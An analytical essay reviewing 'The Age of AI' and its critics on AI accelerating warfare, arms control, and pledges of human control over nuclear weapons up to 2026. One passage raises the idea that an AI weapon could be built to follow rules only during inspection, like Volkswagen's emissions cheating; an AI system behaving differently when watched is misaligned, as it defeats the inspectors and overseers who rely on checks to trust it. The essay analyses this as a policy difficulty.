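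Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, begins *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter* with the French theorist Paul Virilio, who wrote *Speed and Politics* almost fifty years ago. Virilio argued that power belongs to whoever can move fastest from identifying a target to striking it. His argument explains why armed forces want speed, while *The Age of AI* warns that this speed may outpace human deliberation.

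Popular accounts tend to credit Kissinger. The Cincinnati radio station WVXU (2022) described the book as one Kissinger had written with Schmidt, without naming Huttenlocher. Even Kissinger's article with Allison refers to what "one of us, Kissinger, has pointed out in The Age of AI", as though he had written the book alone.

Shqipmedia's *Paralajmërimi i Henry Kissinger për Inteligjencën Artificiale!*, an Albanian-language article from September 2026, presents Kissinger's view as one of the "prophecies" he left shortly before his death, and names neither the book nor his co-authors. The supposed prophecy is that AI, like a weapon of mass destruction, requires a grand bargain between the superpowers. This matches Kissinger and Allison's 2023 article much better than the book's passages on speed, so the co-author most clearly left out is Allison. The Shqipmedia article also turns their recommendation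 into a prediction. They had urged governments to negotiate, and wrote that it was "difficult to be optimistic" about whether the governments would succeed.

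## What critics said about the book and its remedy

Several reviewers read *The Age of AI* mainly as a book about human reason and said little about its military chapter. The political scientist Joseph Nye wrote one of the warmer reviews, for Project Syndicate in November 2021. He called the book "fascinating" and took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. He listed war among the fields that AI already affects and recommended dealing with the technology's risks "sooner rather than later".

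Major Donald Williams of the US Air Force, writing in the *Air and Space Power Journal*, also liked the book. He picked out mutual restraint and the opacity of cyber weapons as matters for strategists, but found its history less persuasive. *The Age of AI* compares AI to the great changes in how people have explained the world. Williams thought these comparisons left open whether AI differs from earlier inventions that changed human behaviour, such as automatic weapons.

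### Vague and late

John Sutherlin, a political scientist at the University of Louisiana Monroe, was much harsher in *Joint Force Quarterly* in January 2023. He called the book's account of its subject "nebulous" and said it would have been more relevant fifteen years earlier. He thought readers would be less disappointed if they treated it as a policy briefing. He also asked how governments, universities and companies were to "establish limits", as the book urges.

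Sutherlin quotes only part of a sentence from chapter 7, which is about AI in general. In the full sentence, Huttenlocher and colleagues call for limits "on practical actions", like those that already govern people and organisations. Chapter 5 covers weapons in more detail, but much of it explains why the question is hard. Cold War treaties capped the number of warheads or banned whole types of missile. The authors doubt that either method suits AI, because civilians use the same technology and it keeps changing. They suggest studying limits on how a weapon learns and what it may target, but don't propose any. They also concede that verifying the absence of an AI system is "difficult or impossible with the present technology". Sutherlin's question is fair, though they saw the difficulty too.

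The six tasks for leaders vary in how concrete they are, and so in how easily an outsider could tell whether a government had done them. A fail-safe review can be checked because The Age of AI specifies who should carry it out, which systems to examine and what kinds of failure to look for. Regular talks can be checked in part, since the public can usually see that officials have met but not what they discussed. Defining doctrines is harder to check because the book lets governments keep parts of them secret. The non-proliferation task consists largely of questions, and the call for more decision time sets a goal without a method. The task of giving "new attention" to nuclear strategy is too vague to check.

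Outside the list, Chapter 5 also makes the fairly concrete proposal that each country at the frontier of AI set up a national body to keep the country competitive and coordinate research on preventing unwanted escalation.

The complaint that the warning came late is only half right. Fear of automatic retaliation goes back to the Cold War, and a writer in 2008 could have warned about machine speed. But the book's argument that a government may not know what its own weapons will do depends on systems like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017 and played in ways that surprised experts.

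Russell Glenn, of the consultancy Innovative Defense Research, gave a more balanced verdict in his review for the US Army War College, *The Age of AI and Our Human Future* (Glenn, 2023). He calls the book a "short, effective primer" and says readers who know AI well will find little new in it, but he still thinks its implications for national security deserve attention. His assessment seems about right for the passages on speed, since specialists had already worked out most of the routes to escalation and the book brought them to a wider public.

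### Kissinger's earlier alarm

*Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the book unfavorably with "How the Enlightenment Ends", an essay Kissinger wrote on his own for *The Atlantic* in 2018. The reviewer quotes Kissinger's prediction that AI will "make mistakes faster—and of greater magnitude—than humans do" and says this sentiment "is nowhere to be found" in *The Age of AI*.

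Chapter 5 of *The Age of AI* contains something very close to the 2018 prediction, including both the speed of algorithms and the size of their mistakes, so the reviewer's claim is wrong as it stands. In a passage on automated trading, the book says that algorithms react faster than the ablest trader and "occasionally grossly miscalculate", with errors "potentially far beyond the worst human error". It adds that such errors cost money in finance but could be catastrophic in war.

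The tone did change, however. In 2018 Kissinger told readers they "must expect" such mistakes. The Age of AI says they happen "occasionally", and only after explaining how much money the algorithms make. The reviewer's argument is stronger when applied to the whole book, which spends many pages on what AI can do for medicine, science and business.

On war, the book is in some ways more alarming than Kissinger's 2018 essay. In the essay, as summarised by Issues in Science and Technology, Kissinger feared that information was overwhelming wisdom and leaving political leaders no opportunity to reflect. The book adds a second threat, that weapons may act before leaders have finished thinking.

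### Arming while negotiating

A more serious objection is that the book encourages the race it warns about. Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* focuses on the book's argument that the world would be no safer if the United States and its allies stopped developing AI weapons. Human rights groups had warned that autonomous weapons would lead to more violence, and the article says the book's authors "completely disagree".

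That overstates the difference, because the passage Gizmodo quotes is about halting progress on nuclear, cyber and AI technology in general. The Age of AI endorses what it describes as an American aspiration to a world in which nobody, including the United States, has weapons that choose to kill without a human decision.

*The Age of AI* may describe American policy too generously. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission that Schmidt chaired and later at the White House, said on ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that refusing all fully autonomous weapons was probably not "a militarily viable posture". He said this was why the United States had opposed bans on them.

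A few months before the book appeared, Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had argued for arming with AI. The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* says human operators cannot keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without help from machines, and it calls doing without AI "an invitation to disaster." The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* compares this argument to the weapons "gaps" of the Cold War, with China in place of the Soviet Union.

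According to Just Security, an online forum on security and law, the commission also counted faster warfare, which leaves less time and space for de-escalation, as one source of risk. Like the book, the commission thus recommended speed as a defence while warning about its effects.

*The Age of AI* argues that governments should arm and negotiate at the same time. It holds that arms control can begin before a weapon is finished and does not work against defence. It cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits even as their arsenals grew. The treaties of the 1970s restricted missile defences as well as offensive weapons, so that each side could still retaliate and neither had to fear a sudden disadvantage. For AI, the book calls for reciprocal limits that each side can verify.

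The superpowers could accept a ceiling on nuclear warheads because, once each could survive an attack and retaliate, extra warheads gained it little. Limits on speed would lack this advantage, because each side benefits from being faster than its opponent and there is no obvious point at which both are fast enough.

Suppose two rival states can each disable the other's computer networks within one minute. They agree that an officer must approve any counterattack, a step that takes five minutes. A state that secretly removes its officer can strike back before its rival has approved anything. If the rival has already cheated, a state that keeps its officer may lose its networks before the officer decides. Each state therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both kept the agreement.

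Inspection may not solve this problem, because a small change in computer code could be enough to remove the officer from the decision, and it would be hard to detect. Huttenlocher and colleagues admit that governments may assume their rivals will go "one step further" than they have pledged. Issues in Science and Technology raises a related difficulty with the book's suggestion of licensing AI. Volkswagen's cars detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over, and a weapon could similarly be made to follow the rules only during an inspection.

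The rule against irretrievable strategic actions partly meets the objection, because it leaves states free to compete over quick defences. But The Age of AI also says that digital defence may require "tactical offense", which makes defence hard to separate from the actions the rule forbids. The book also predicts that deterrence in the AI age will come partly from "the speed of potential AI responses". If so, a state that agrees to slow down gives up some of its protection. Chapter 5 never explains why a government would agree to this while doubting that its rival had.

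### What governments have done

The United States took up the fail-safe review more directly than any other part of the book's remedy. By December 2023 the Defense Department was carrying out a review that Congress had ordered, according to Arms Control Today. The review covered false warnings of attack, and reducing those would mean fewer times when a president had to decide in a hurry. Little of this can be credited to the book, because Nunn and Moniz were campaigning for a review before it came out.

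Schmidt's commission more plausibly influenced the other main development, a series of promises about human control. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the commission's 2021 report recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. That year he suggested at the White House that the United States promise not to use AI for such decisions, and he recalled that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, nevertheless included a promise of human control.

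American officials then sought a similar statement from China. On 16 November 2024, a year after Kissinger and Allison urged the two presidents to discuss AI, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, said on the same podcast that he "wouldn't call it an agreement", but that the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

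Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, collects these and later statements in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). They differ in how much they cover:

| Date | Who | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
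| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human judgment has "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| 2026 | United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

The Biden–Xi statement is narrower than the 2022 Western one. It covers the decision but does not mention the information a president would base it on. None of the passages Kimball quotes sets a minimum time for the decision.

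A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting and assessing it takes 8 minutes, and sending the launch order and firing the weapons takes 7. If the president wants to retaliate before the missile lands, that leaves

30 − 8 − 7 = 15 minutes.

Promising that a human will decide does not give that person more time. If the rival's next missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, the president has only 5 minutes left to decide, even if the promise is kept.

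A person who is rushed may also have only nominal control. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because few leaders would want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine. Ford, who once ran arms control policy at the State Department, worries more about people who approve whatever the computer recommends. He cites a report that one operator using the American targeting system Maven can approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. A human still approves each target, but in as little as 45 seconds instead of two minutes. Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether the operators are careless or just better equipped.

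Ford sees another gap in conventional war, where an AI choosing targets might select a command post that also controls nuclear weapons. The enemy could conclude that a nuclear attack had begun and feel pressure to fire its missiles before it lost them. Humans would still make every nuclear decision, as promised, but the AI's strike would have left them frightened and short of time.

Vaddi hopes that AI in early warning could give a president more time. In the example above, a system that cut detection and assessment from 8 minutes to 3 would leave the president 20 minutes instead of 15. Ford adds that a president now probably chooses from a short list of prepared attacks, and that AI could quickly work out alternatives, such as ones that spare certain targets.

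Kimball wants to rule out that second use. He argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative, human solutions. He and Ford disagree about whether such a tool would widen or narrow a president's choices. Nobody has evidence from a real nuclear crisis to settle this, but Ford is right that it is fair to compare the tool with the few options a president has now, not with days of expert advice.

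Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "insufficient", and points out that states have not agreed on definitions or ways to enforce it. He proposes regular reports by the nuclear-armed states, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that stop an AI-enabled action from leading to nuclear escalation. AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. These measures would help ensure that nothing is launched if the human runs out of time, but they would not give that person more time.

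Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president who intends to wait until an attack has landed does not have to decide within 15 minutes, and can first find out whether the attack is real. This proposal comes closest to the "accepted methods" that *The Age of AI* asks for but does not name.

The politics of 2026 are unfavourable to the book's remedy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February, and a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. According to Kimball, the main nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how they would put human control into practice.

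Waiting out an attack also requires a second-strike capability, which for the United States depends mainly on submarines. McGuire doubts that submarines can count on staying hidden even for the next five to ten years, because AI is getting better at picking faint signals out of noise. Vaddi does not think such detection is close. AI makes waiting more valuable, but if McGuire is right, it will also make governments more reluctant to wait.
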